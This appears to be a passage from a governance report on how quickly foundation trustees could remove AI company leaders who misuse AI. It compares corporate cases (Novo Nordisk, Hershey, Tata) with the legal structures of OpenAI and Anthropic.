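Distant trustees would probably take longer to detect misuse. They follow the company through its accounts, its share price if it has one, and comparisons with other companies. These work well for judging an ordinary company such as a brewery. At an AI company, the first signs of misuse would more likely be an odd entry in an access log, a large block of computers assigned to a project nobody will describe, or an engineer who has started sleeping badly. Quarterly accounts would show none of these. Hansmann and Thomsen accept that trustees can be too distant, and doubt that trustees who lived and met in Tahiti could govern a Danish company well.

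The opposing view is that the closeness that helps trustees see a problem may also keep them from acting on it. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, a later draft covering 110 companies, suggest that distance might help in two ways. It could stop managers from co-opting the trustees, or make trustees identify more strongly with their role as stand-ins for the founder. They think only the second is a promising explanation for the companies' strong profits, but their data cannot separate the two. Either would make it easier to dismiss a chief executive, and the turnover figures fit both.

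Danish law once required more than half of the trustees at some foundation-owned banks to sit on the bank's own board as well. Trustees who did so had ample access to the bank. Yet several foundation-owned banks failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and part of the blame fell on a lack of active ownership. The Danish legislature removed the requirement in 2011. Banks with ordinary owners failed in the same crisis, so the overlap may not have been decisive, but it did not guarantee that anyone would step in.

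The two views are compatible, because trustees can be independent of the managers and still be well informed. Sitting on the company board gives a trustee access to its papers, but also friendships with its managers. This may be why returns were best when the two boards shared one or two members, who can tell the other trustees what is going on while those trustees owe the chief executive nothing. Hansmann and Thomsen offer much the same explanation. If leaders were hiding something, trustees would also need a source of information that management does not control, and the index does not measure whether they have one.

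### Why profits and survival are poor guides

Thomsen and colleagues estimate that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Part of the reason is that founders usually give a foundation an existing company, so businesses that fail early rarely become foundation-owned. Lenders also seem to trust these companies. *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies in several countries. According to Thomsen's review, the study found that foundation-owned companies had better credit ratings and easier loan terms. But lenders mainly care about repayment, and a company could repay its loans on time while its leaders were misusing its AI.

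Companies that end up owned by foundations may already have been good ones. Thomsen's 2018 review reports a study that matched companies changing to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. If foundation ownership did not make those companies more profitable, the companies' profits are weak evidence that the trustees were vigilant.

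Even a real effect on profits would reveal little about emergencies, because averages hide rare events. Suppose that each company in Hansmann and Thomsen's study faced a true emergency once a century. About 1% of the yearly observations would then contain one, or five or six in the whole sample. If the trustees mishandled every one of them, and return on assets fell each time from the average of 5.1% to the lowest figure in the data, −22.7%, the overall average would drop by

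*0.01 × (5.1 + 22.7) ≈ 0.3 percentage points.*

That is less than a third of the difference associated with a single point of managerial distance. A foundation could therefore be excellent in normal years and ineffective in a crisis without the statistics showing it. Trustees who seem passive on average might also act within a day if they had to.

The studies provide no evidence on how long foundation boards take to enforce their decisions. They record that a chief executive was replaced or a manager left, but not whether anyone refused to hand over the company. Histories of individual disputes, such as those at Novo Nordisk and Hershey, are better suited to that question because they give dates and describe how people fought back.

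## Past cases in which foundations overruled a company

### Novo Nordisk, 2025

In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has 77% of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk, pushed out the company's chief executive and, six months later, most of the company's board. Novo Nordisk makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, and in 2024 it was briefly the most valuable company in Europe.

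Novo Nordisk's share price started falling in mid-2024. Eli Lilly was selling a more effective obesity drug, and Novo Nordisk's intended successor to Wegovy disappointed in trials. By May 2025 the shares had lost 53% in a year (Kresge, 2025, *Ozempic CEO’s exit from Novo started with Teams call surprise*). On 16 May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would step down. Novo Nordisk (2025) described this as a mutual agreement, but added that the foundation's board had started the discussion about replacing him sooner. Jørgensen told Kresge that he had joined a video call with the company's chair, Helge Lund, expecting a routine catch-up. After just over a day of further meetings, he understood that the board wanted a new leader.

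The foundation therefore took about ten months from the start of the decline to the chief executive's removal. Nobody has published when its trustees decided to act, so we can't separate the time they took to detect the problem from the time they took to decide. Lack of information is a poor explanation for the delay, since the share price was public. The head of the foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, sat on the company board, and Novo Holdings (2025) shows that the company's vice chair, Henrik Poulsen, was also a director of Novo Holdings. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had himself run Novo Nordisk for 16 years. The trustees probably spent most of those months working out whether the decline was due to a bad year or bad management.

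Jørgensen stayed in charge until his successor, Mike Doustdar, took over in August, at least eleven weeks after the announcement. Those weeks count as time taken to enforce the decision, although nobody was in a hurry. Jørgensen had done nothing wrong, he said he respected the decision, and employees applauded him at headquarters.

Replacing the board was harder. Sørensen began attending its meetings as an observer in May because the foundation wanted to be "closer to the discussions", according to Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. The company board then proposed adding a few new directors, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, 158 days after the chief executive's removal, the company announced that the two sides had failed to agree and that Lund, Poulsen and five independent directors would leave.

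Sørensen complained that the board had been "too slow in recognizing" how the American market was changing, BioPharma Dive reported. The company had kept hiring, and in September it announced about 9,000 job cuts. His criticism is fair, but it also applies to the foundation. If the directors should have seen the change coming, so should the trustees, who had their own people in the boardroom and took about sixteen months after the share price began to fall to act against the board. Sørensen conceded that these things are easier to see in hindsight, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up*.

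Shareholders met on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. This was close to the minimum, because Danish law requires listed companies to give three weeks' notice. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) had not wanted to wait another 132 days for the annual meeting in March. Its majority guaranteed the result of the vote. The seven directors left that day, and shareholders elected four people, with Sørensen as chair. A late change to the foundation's list of candidates did not delay the meeting.

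Sørensen now chairs both the foundation and the company. Bloomberg's *Novo Chairman’s Power Grab Leaves No Doubt About Who’s in Charge* (2025) concluded that this settled who runs Novo Nordisk. His dual role reduces the separation between the foundation and the company's management, and he must now judge a management team he has promised to support.

All this happened when the trouble was fairly easy to detect, because the foundation's own wealth was shrinking and anyone could see the falling share price every trading day.

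### Hershey, 2002

The trustees behind the chocolate company Hershey had about as much voting power as Novo Nordisk's foundation, and they lost. The Milton Hershey School Trust funds a boarding school for poor children in Pennsylvania. In 2002 it held about a third of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. More than half of its money was in this one company, so the trustees decided to sell. Management opposed them, and the state's attorney general, who supervises charitable trusts, went to court to stop them. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, reconstruct the dispute day by day:

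| Date in 2002 | Event | Days since the news |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | *The Wall Street Journal* reveals the planned sale | 0 |
| 7 August | Trustees meet all day and decide to continue | 13 |
| 12 August | Attorney general goes to court | 18 |
| 23 August | He asks for an order halting the sale | 29 |
| 4 September | Judge grants the order | 41 |
| 14 September | Deadline for bids | 51 |
| 17 September | Trustees vote 10 to 7 to reject every bid | 54 |
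| 14 November | Attorney general announces that ten trustees will leave | 112 |

The attorney general, Mike Fisher, learned of the sale no later than the public did and had to act before the trustees signed a contract. GlobeSt (2002) reported that he complained about the speed of the sale. Potential buyers were already touring the factories, and Just Food cited reports that the trustees could reach a deal within weeks. Fisher got his court order ten days before bids were due. The judge ruled the day after the hearing, sooner than the press had expected, and many legal observers had thought he would refuse. The trustees appealed the next day. On 17 September, after ten hours of discussion, they abandoned the sale, even though the chewing gum company Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion. The appeal court upheld the order the following day.

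The court took only twelve days to grant an emergency order, which is encouraging if trustees might need a judge's help against an AI company's leaders. But Fisher was asking the judge to keep things as they were, and the order practically enforced itself, because no buyer wants to pay $12.5 billion for a company that the seller may have no right to sell.

The trustees held 77 per cent of the votes, but people at the company did a lot to defeat them without breaking any rules. The chief executive recorded a statement disagreeing with the sale, and the company broadcast it online every half hour. A former marketing executive shaped the opposition's message for the media, and a former chief executive was Fisher's main witness. Residents held rallies and put up yard signs. The chair of the trustees received death threats and had an armed guard at home. Fisher was running for governor, and the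 previous December his own office had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify.

Klick and Sitkoff also use the episode to test how well the trustees had been overseeing the company. Their event study estimates how much of the change in Hershey's share price was not explained by the movement of the whole market. The shares closed at $62.50 the day before news of the planned sale and at $78.30 on the day itself, and Klick and Sitkoff attribute a rise of more than 25% to the plan. When the trustees cancelled the sale, the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00, and they attribute a fall of nearly 12% to the cancellation.

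Klick and Sitkoff argue that trustees with a majority of votes could already have made the company do whatever a good new owner would do. If the trustees had been getting the best out of management, the prospect of a new owner should not have raised the company's value by a quarter. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion in total, and that poor stewardship was costing the trust about $850 million.

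A buyer might have paid extra because it expected savings from a merger, or because its managers wanted to run a larger company, and neither reason implies that Hershey's trustees were lax. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trustees were forgoing money either way. That is a good answer about the trust's finances, but it doesn't show that the trustees' oversight was poor. Klick and Sitkoff also accept that they can't tell from one company how large the problem is at other trusts, although they think the price movements were far too large to be chance.

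Other critics dispute that the trustees should have wanted the money. The judge noted that the trust's income had always covered the school's costs. Eldar and Orberg argue that a nonprofit may reasonably prefer one steady business to a diversified portfolio, which can shrink in a recession at the same time as donations. A local official told *Florida Trend* that the town would lose part of its identity if the company went, and that outsiders might not understand this. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* finds that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way, but calls the conduct of the attorney general and the courts outrageous.

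The event study is therefore modest evidence that the trustees had been passive in ordinary years, but it doesn't show how they would have reacted to misconduct.

### Tata Sons, 2016

Charitable trusts own about two-thirds of Tata Sons, the holding company of one of India's largest business groups. Cyrus Mistry became its chairman in December 2012. His family owned 18.47% of the shares, according to BloombergQuint's *Tata-Mistry Case*. After a period of disagreements, a majority of the directors removed him on 24 October 2016, and his predecessor, Ratan Tata, immediately took over as interim chairman.

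Enforcing the decision to remove Mistry as chairman therefore took less than a day. He kept his ordinary seat on the board for another 105 days, until shareholders voted him off on 6 February 2017. NDTV reports that a permanent successor, who had been running the group's software company, was appointed on 12 January, 80 days after Mistry's removal as chairman. The decision may have been less sudden than it looked from outside, but nobody can measure detection or decision time because there is no public date for when the disagreements became serious.

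The litigation took much longer. In December 2016, two of the Mistry family's investment firms went to a company law tribunal, alleging mismanagement and unfair treatment of minority shareholders. The tribunal ruled that directors could remove the chairman without a selection committee, according to Business Insider India's *Ratan Tata wins the fight against Cyrus Mistry at the Supreme Court*. In December 2019 an appeal tribunal disagreed and ordered Mistry's reinstatement. The order was to take effect after four months, according to Money9 (2021), but the Supreme Court suspended it on 10 January 2020. On 26 March 2021, four years and five months after the removal, the Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons. It later refused to review its judgment, although Ramachandran and Ramesh (2022), in *Tata Vs Mistry*, urged it to reconsider the principles it had applied to the role of a company's board.

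Mistry never returned to office, even after a tribunal ruled that he should. The four-year delay helped the side already in control. If a dismissed AI company leader were still running the data centres during the court case, the same delay would help the leader instead.

### How long each step took

The Hershey column below covers the attorney general's action against the trustees, because he was the overseer who succeeded. In that column, his decision dates from the first court filing and took effect with the judge's order.

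| | Novo Nordisk's chief executive | Novo Nordisk's board | Hershey sale | Tata chairman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning to decision | about 10 months | about 16 months | 18 days | unknown |
| Decision to effect | at least 11 weeks | 24 days | 23 days | same day |
| Later legal challenge | none known | none known | 13 days | over 4 years |

The votes themselves were quick. The Tata directors needed one board meeting, Hershey's trustees needed ten hours, and Novo Nordisk's shareholders needed one meeting, whose result everybody knew in advance. But getting to a vote could be slow. Although the Novo Nordisk Foundation had enough votes to replace the directors all along, it first tried to reach an agreement with them, and those talks may have used up much of the 158 days after the chief executive's removal. Trustees who expect to keep working with a company will usually want to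 negotiate first, but in an emergency they would have to be willing to skip that step.

Even the quick steps may be too slow for an AI company. If a foundation could no longer stop the company's leaders after thirty days, as in the invented example earlier, a 24-day wait for a shareholders' meeting would leave it six days to notice the problem, decide what to do and regain control of the computers.

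Three famous disputes are also not a representative sample. They are famous because people fought in public, so they probably involved more resistance than the average intervention. When a foundation's chair privately persuades a chief executive to retire early, outsiders may never know, and the absence of such cases makes foundations look slower than they are. Outsiders also don't hear about trustees who had doubts and did nothing, unless the company later collapses, which makes foundations look more willing to act than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

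Trustees can also be distracted by their own problems. When another company wanted to buy Hershey in 2016, the trust was dealing with investigations and changes in its membership. Fortune (2016) quoted someone who had written a book on Hershey and thought these problems might weaken the trust's resistance to a deal.

### What an AI company's leaders could resist

No dismissed leader in these disputes tried to keep physical control of the business. Jørgensen helped with the handover, the Novo Nordisk directors called the meeting that replaced them, and Mistry's side went to court. So the cases show how long legal enforcement took, but not how long it would take to regain operational control from a leader who resists. They do show what trustees normally rely on, and a leader could resist some of it more easily than the rest.

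Notice periods give leaders time to resist, because they stay in charge until the period ends. This was harmless at Novo Nordisk, but the leaders of an AI company could use 24 days to copy model weights, change passwords or finish the project that worried the trustees. Trustees who could replace directors without a meeting would avoid this delay.

Court orders are harder to ignore openly, but leaders could still evade some of them. A judge can easily find out whether somebody has sold a chocolate company, but would find it much harder to tell whether a team has stopped using an unreleased model, and the people best able to check might work for the leaders. Leaders could also appeal and, unlike Mistry, might still be in control while they did. An order to the owner of the data centres would probably work better than one to the leaders, since the owner has its own business to protect.

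**Banks and suppliers** played a less visible part in these cases because nobody seriously disputed who could sign for the company. Wrigley's bid was partly in cash, and lenders would have been reluctant to finance a purchase that a court had forbidden. An AI company depends on banks and suppliers for its data centres. The danger is that two people could each claim to be chief executive while suppliers keep dealing with the one they know. Trustees could shorten this period of confusion by sending suppliers clear proof of the new appointment on the day of the vote.

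Trustees are most likely to lose the support of **employees**. Novo Nordisk's staff were fond of Jørgensen but kept working after he left. Much of the company and its town opposed Hershey's trustees, who gave in within eight weeks. OpenAI's directors faced a similar revolt when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. AI could also make leaders less dependent on employees, so employees might be able to block the trustees' decision but not stop the leaders.

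Trustees also need somebody to put in charge. Tata Sons had a former chairman who could start the same day, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation's chair had run Novo Nordisk himself. Most trustees of an AI company could not run it themselves, so their interim chief executive would probably have to come from existing management, and they would need to be sure that this person had no part in the misconduct.

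## What the legal documents let trustees do, and how fast

The Novo Nordisk Foundation had to wait 24 days for a shareholders' meeting before it could replace Novo Nordisk's directors. Trustees at OpenAI and Anthropic could probably skip that wait. Both companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets shareholders act by signing a written consent, with no meeting and no notice period, unless the company's charter forbids it. At each company, the trustees hold all the shares of a special class that carries the power to choose directors. Their signed consent would take effect as soon as they delivered it to the company.

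That is about as fast as corporate law allows. Other parts of the documents could still slow the trustees down or leave them a vote short.

### OpenAI's Class N shares

The OpenAI Foundation controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, through its Class N shares. The shares' main terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not object to OpenAI's restructuring. As long as the Foundation holds the shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. In the memorandum, the word "sole" applies to appointing directors but not to removing them, so other shareholders may also have some power of removal, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements. Only the Foundation can decide to give up the shares.

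The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These rules stop leaders from lawfully escaping the Foundation's control through dilution or a sale, but they are less useful against leaders willing to break the law.

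One clause in the memorandum might help trustees investigate. OpenAI must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Trustees could try to use this clause to borrow a few engineers and an unreleased model to go through the access logs, so that they wouldn't have to rely on weaker AI than the people they oversee. But management would know exactly which engineers they had borrowed. The company's lawyers might well object too, because the clause seems to have been written for charitable projects.

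### Can the safety committee stop a model nobody has released?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Management normally decides whether to release a model. An internal advisory group assesses each OpenAI model, and the chief executive or a stand-in then decides whether it is safe enough (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

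It is unclear whether the committee could also stop leaders from using an unreleased model inside the company, because its powers come from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it, about overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The attorney general gets a copy of the contract, which is not public.

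The best argument that the committee has authority over internal models rests on the word "development", since a model in development has not yet been released. Using a model inside the company might also count as deploying it. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release. It does not mention stopping a training run or shutting down a model that is writing its successor's code. The approval right is also supposed to match the committee's practice before the restructuring, which outsiders can't check.

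The committee could probably insist on safeguards for an internal model, and it would have a decent but contestable case for shutting one down. A contestable case would be of little use in an emergency, because lawyers could spend a week arguing over the meaning of "security" while the model kept running.

The Foundation can replace the company's directors, who can shut down anything the company runs, so it does not need to win that argument. On safety and security questions, the memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so a director could not justify continuing a dangerous project because it was profitable.

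### Two boards with mostly the same members

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, was the one person who had to stay off the company board after the restructuring. He may attend all meetings of that board and its committees. He also receives the papers directors regularly get, plus any others they receive about AI safety and security. This gives him good access to what management has told the directors, but no obvious way to learn what it hasn't told them.

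In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded an alignment nonprofit, and advises the US government's AI standards centre. He recuses himself from OpenAI matters in the government job. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. His research background makes him better placed than most trustees to notice when a technical explanation makes no sense.

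In the memorandum, OpenAI promised that within a year of the restructuring, at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment may not fulfil this promise, because he was not a director when OpenAI made it. Read strictly, the promise required one of the existing directors to leave the company board.

The overlap makes the Foundation's power over directors quick to use but not very useful. If most of the company's directors want to dismiss the chief executive, they can do it without the Foundation. If they don't, the same people will probably vote the same way when they meet as trustees. The Class N shares matter most when the two boards disagree, which is unlikely when they have nearly the same members and the same chair, Bret Taylor. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, has another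 worry about directors who serve on both boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has agreed to train these directors every year on their duties to each board.

### The 21-day notice

The Foundation has to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of the operating company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
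- a charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares in some other way;
- moving the headquarters of the Foundation or the company out of California.

The list does not include removing directors, dismissing a chief executive or halting a release, so trustees could do all three without waiting. They would have to wait before handing the company to somebody else to resolve a crisis, since that would be a change of control. The wait could also last longer than 21 days, because a notice that omits material facts does not count, and one that arrives after five o'clock counts from the next business day.

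A separate clause requires advance notice, with no number of days, of any material change to the SSC's authority. Trustees who discovered in the middle of a crisis that the committee's powers were too narrow would have to tell the attorney general before widening them. (These are California's terms. Delaware's attorney general carried out a separate review.)

The attorney general might also help the trustees, or at least make them worry about failing to act. His office meets senior company staff every quarter and members of one of the Foundation's committees twice a year, and it can take disputes under the memorandum to a San Francisco court. These meetings probably wouldn't uncover a secret project, but the Hershey case suggests that a state official can move quickly once a problem comes to light.

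### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has no equivalent of the SSC. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) acts almost entirely by choosing directors. The company created the trust because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges, PBC status alone leaves directors directly accountable only to shareholders.

The structure became more complicated when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale had closed. The company now has five classes of share, which Anthropic described in its S-1 registration statement:

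| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
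| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. Before the sale, ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors and investors with preferred shares elected the third, according to loops. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the founders can now use their single share to outvote everybody else on all three. The trust kept its right to fill the other four seats.

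Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public's. The power ends once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days. Power shared among seven people is harder for one rogue leader to use than a personal majority would be, although two of the seven are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, who chairs the board.

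Once the founders' share is gone, directors will start serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Under Delaware law, shareholders can normally remove directors with staggered terms only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise. A trust that could no longer remove directors at will would be much slower to act in an emergency, so the charter's wording on removal could matter a great deal.

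Trustees have little authority beyond choosing directors. The S-1 excludes them from day-to-day management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They have a limited veto over some risk reports. Normally the chief executive and another company officer decide whether a report is adequate, but if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the claim that other companies' AI already poses similar risks, both the company board and the trust must approve the report. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes this rule, which is in a company policy, not the charter. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that gives the board the final word on releasing a dangerous model.

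Trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain actions. Under the charter in force before the sale, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. According to loops, the purpose is presumably to let trustees stop such a transfer through the directors they choose. The notice requirement is a sensible precaution against a bad deal done openly, but somebody secretly copying the weights would be very unlikely to comply with it.

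### The designated director

The trust chooses four of the board's seven directors, but it has full control over only three of those seats. The fourth belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and employees then vote on the question. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

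Suppose that the trustees want to dismiss the chief executive and none of the directors agrees. The trustees can immediately replace three of the four. The nominating committee then blocks the removal of the fourth, and employees prepare to vote. In the meantime, the board has three new directors, the designated director and the three whom the founders elected. Even if the chief executive has to sit out the vote on his own job, it could easily come to

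*3 for dismissal, 3 against,*

and the motion fails. Whoever holds the designated seat has the deciding vote.

Evidence of wrongdoing by the chief executive would not necessarily solve this. A designated director who sincerely thought the trustees were overreacting would have done nothing wrong, so removing that director would be a removal without cause, the only kind in which the committee can intervene. The employees might then end up deciding, and employees tend to like their chief executives, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

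The vacant seat made matters worse, because at the end of October the trust still had only three directors on a board of six. Under the pre-sale charter that loops describes, the chief executive has an additional vote to break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. He would presumably have a conflict over his own dismissal, but he would have a much better claim to break a tie over whether to investigate a project, change who can use a model or hire outside auditors, and those questions would come up first.

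One of the trust's own five positions was also vacant. The remaining trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, but Zinner notes that they must tell the nominating committee in advance. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely.

### Who can override or rewrite the trust

Mowshowitz thinks founders and employees could together overrule the trust, and the employees' vote on the designated director is one way they could do so. Changing the trust itself would be more drastic, and Anthropic has described that possibility since the beginning.

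*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the three original ways to amend the trust. Trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. Trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the trustees behaved badly. The required majority was to grow over time, as the company's technology became more powerful.

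The exact majority has been hard to find. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a supermajority clause from an older charter, in which one option was 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's share. AI Lab Watch was not sure this was the failsafe and suggested the real one might be in the trust agreement. loops reached a similar conclusion in October 2026, after finding nothing in the charter then in force that let other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until it filed the S-1 later that month.

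The old figure may well be out of date, but it shows how the founders' new share could change the arithmetic. If the test were 85% of the general vote, founders who voted together would start with 50.1% and would need

*(85 − 50.1) ÷ 49.9 ≈ 70%*

of the remaining votes, some of which are their own. (Each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares.) That is a high bar, but a popular chief executive might clear it in a public fight with the trustees.

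Delaware requires at least ten days' notice of a shareholders' meeting. Trustees who acted first would therefore have at least ten days before anyone could change the trust, unless the founders and their allies could collect enough written consents to act without a meeting. A failsafe against rogue trustees is reasonable, but the people who can use it include those the trustees are supposed to check.

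The trust would get little help from outside shareholders. According to Sharma, investors who want to enforce the trust agreement must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. Nobody who bought in the public sale can qualify before November 2027. Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google about 13.4%, but both have non-voting shares. In practice, that leaves the trustees, the company and the founders' joint company to enforce the agreement, and the last two could be on the other side of the dispute.

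### From alarm to a new chief executive

Say that a trustee learns on a Monday morning that the chief executive is diverting computers to a secret project.

**At OpenAI**, the trustee first has to get the Foundation's board together. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the whole board is a quorum, and a majority of those present can then decide. The memorandum sets no quorum or notice period, so these depend on the Foundation's bylaws. Boards can also act in writing without a meeting, but only if every director signs. Sam Altman has been one of the Foundation's directors, and he would be very unlikely to sign his own dismissal. A board that includes him would therefore have to meet to dismiss him, and it generally has to notify him of the meeting. Bylaws commonly require about a day's notice of an urgent meeting, so he would probably have at least a day's warning, even if nobody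 told him what the meeting was for.

If the Foundation's board votes to act, the rest could take an afternoon. Someone signs a consent for the Class N shares that removes Altman and any directors loyal to him from the company board and fills the empty seats. The directors now all agree, so they can dismiss him as chief executive and appoint an interim replacement in writing, without another meeting.

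**At Anthropic**, the four trustees are all outsiders and can discuss the matter by phone without telling management. They can sign a consent for the Class T share the same day, unless the trust agreement or the charter makes them wait. But they can't remove the three directors the founders elected, so those directors must get notice of the company board's meeting and can attend it. The board can't act in writing instead, because Dario and Daniela Amodei would both have to sign.

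The quorum requirement could also block action. With seven seats, the default quorum is four, so the trust's four directors can hold a meeting by themselves if they all attend. If one of their seats is vacant or in dispute, the other three directors could prevent any decision by not attending. Anthropic's bylaws may set a different quorum, which can be as low as a third of the board. Trustees would want to know the number before that Monday.

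The table gives rough estimates of the shortest plausible times, based on Delaware's default rules and assuming that the trustees already agree, their lawyers have drafted the papers, and replacement directors are ready to serve.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees meet and vote | 1 to 2 days | A few hours |
| Trustees replace company directors | A few hours | A few hours for three of them; a week or more if employees vote on the fourth |
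| Company board dismisses the chief executive and names another | A few hours | 1 to 2 days |
| **Total if nobody goes to court** | **About 2 days** | **About 2 days, or well over a week with an employee vote** |
| Temporary court order | Several days | Several days |
| Court ruling | 1 to 4 months | 1 to 4 months |

Two days is much faster than anything in the histories of Novo Nordisk or Hershey, but it is optimistic. Trustees rarely agree immediately, and most reputable candidates will have questions before they join the board of a company in crisis. OpenAI's trustees could move faster than Anthropic's because most of them already sit on the company board and could run it for a while with a few seats empty. Anthropic's trustees would need to have found replacement directors beforehand. As a listed company, Anthropic would also have to report the departure of its chief executive or a director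 within four business days, so any dispute would soon be public.

At both companies, the chief executive would probably find out about a day before losing the job, which is plenty of time to copy files or call sympathetic engineers. Trustees could reduce the risk by asking the company's security staff to freeze certain access in the meantime, but they have no direct authority over those staff.

### If the chief executive goes to court

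A dismissed leader can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, a specialist business court without juries, to decide who the lawful directors and officers are. Section 225 of the state's corporation law provides a fast procedure for this, which trustees can also use if the leader refuses to accept the dismissal.

Even a fast court ruling on a boardroom dispute can take months. In 2022 the board of Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, split four against four in a fight between its chief executive and its chair. The case reached the court in February, and the court ruled in June. *Klaassen v. Allegro* is closer to what trustees might face. In November 2012 the directors of a software company dismissed its founder, Eldon Klaassen, as chief executive at a board meeting, without warning. He sued the following June, the Court of Chancery ruled against him in October, and Delaware's Supreme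 Court agreed in March 2014. He lost largely because he had gone along with the dismissal for months and had helped his successor, so a leader who fought from the first day would have a better case.

Courts can also undo decisions that trustees rush through by deception. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer*, directors secretly arranged to issue new shares to an investor, who used them to remove the company's founder in July 2001. The founder had enough votes to stop the plan if he had known about it, and the court undid it in January 2002. The Klaassen judgments likewise accept that a court can set aside a decision if the directors tricked a colleague to get it. OpenAI's trustees would therefore take a legal risk if they invited Altman to a meeting under false pretences. The Adlerstein argument would be weaker at Anthropic, because its founders could not have voted out the trust's directors even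 with full warning.

If the response window is short, a temporary order matters more than the final ruling. While such a case is going on, the court often issues a "status quo order", which settles who runs the company and forbids unusual transactions. The court can do this within days. A judge with limited evidence might leave the old chief executive in place, or might put the new one in charge with limited powers. Trustees with signed consents and clear minutes would have a good chance of getting the new chief executive put in charge, but a muddled vote would make the judge more likely to keep the old one.

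These orders usually let the company carry on its ordinary business, such as paying staff and serving customers. At an AI company, ordinary business also includes training the next model and running thousands of agents on internal research, so a standard order could let a leader continue the project that alarmed the trustees. The trustees' lawyers would have to ask for specific limits on computers, model weights and access, and explain on the first day why a judge should grant them.

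## The 2023 OpenAI crisis: a quick decision that did not hold

On Friday 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The dismissal is the only known attempt by a nonprofit board to remove the head of a leading AI company.

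The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. These four dismissed Altman, which they could do without first replacing a separate company board.

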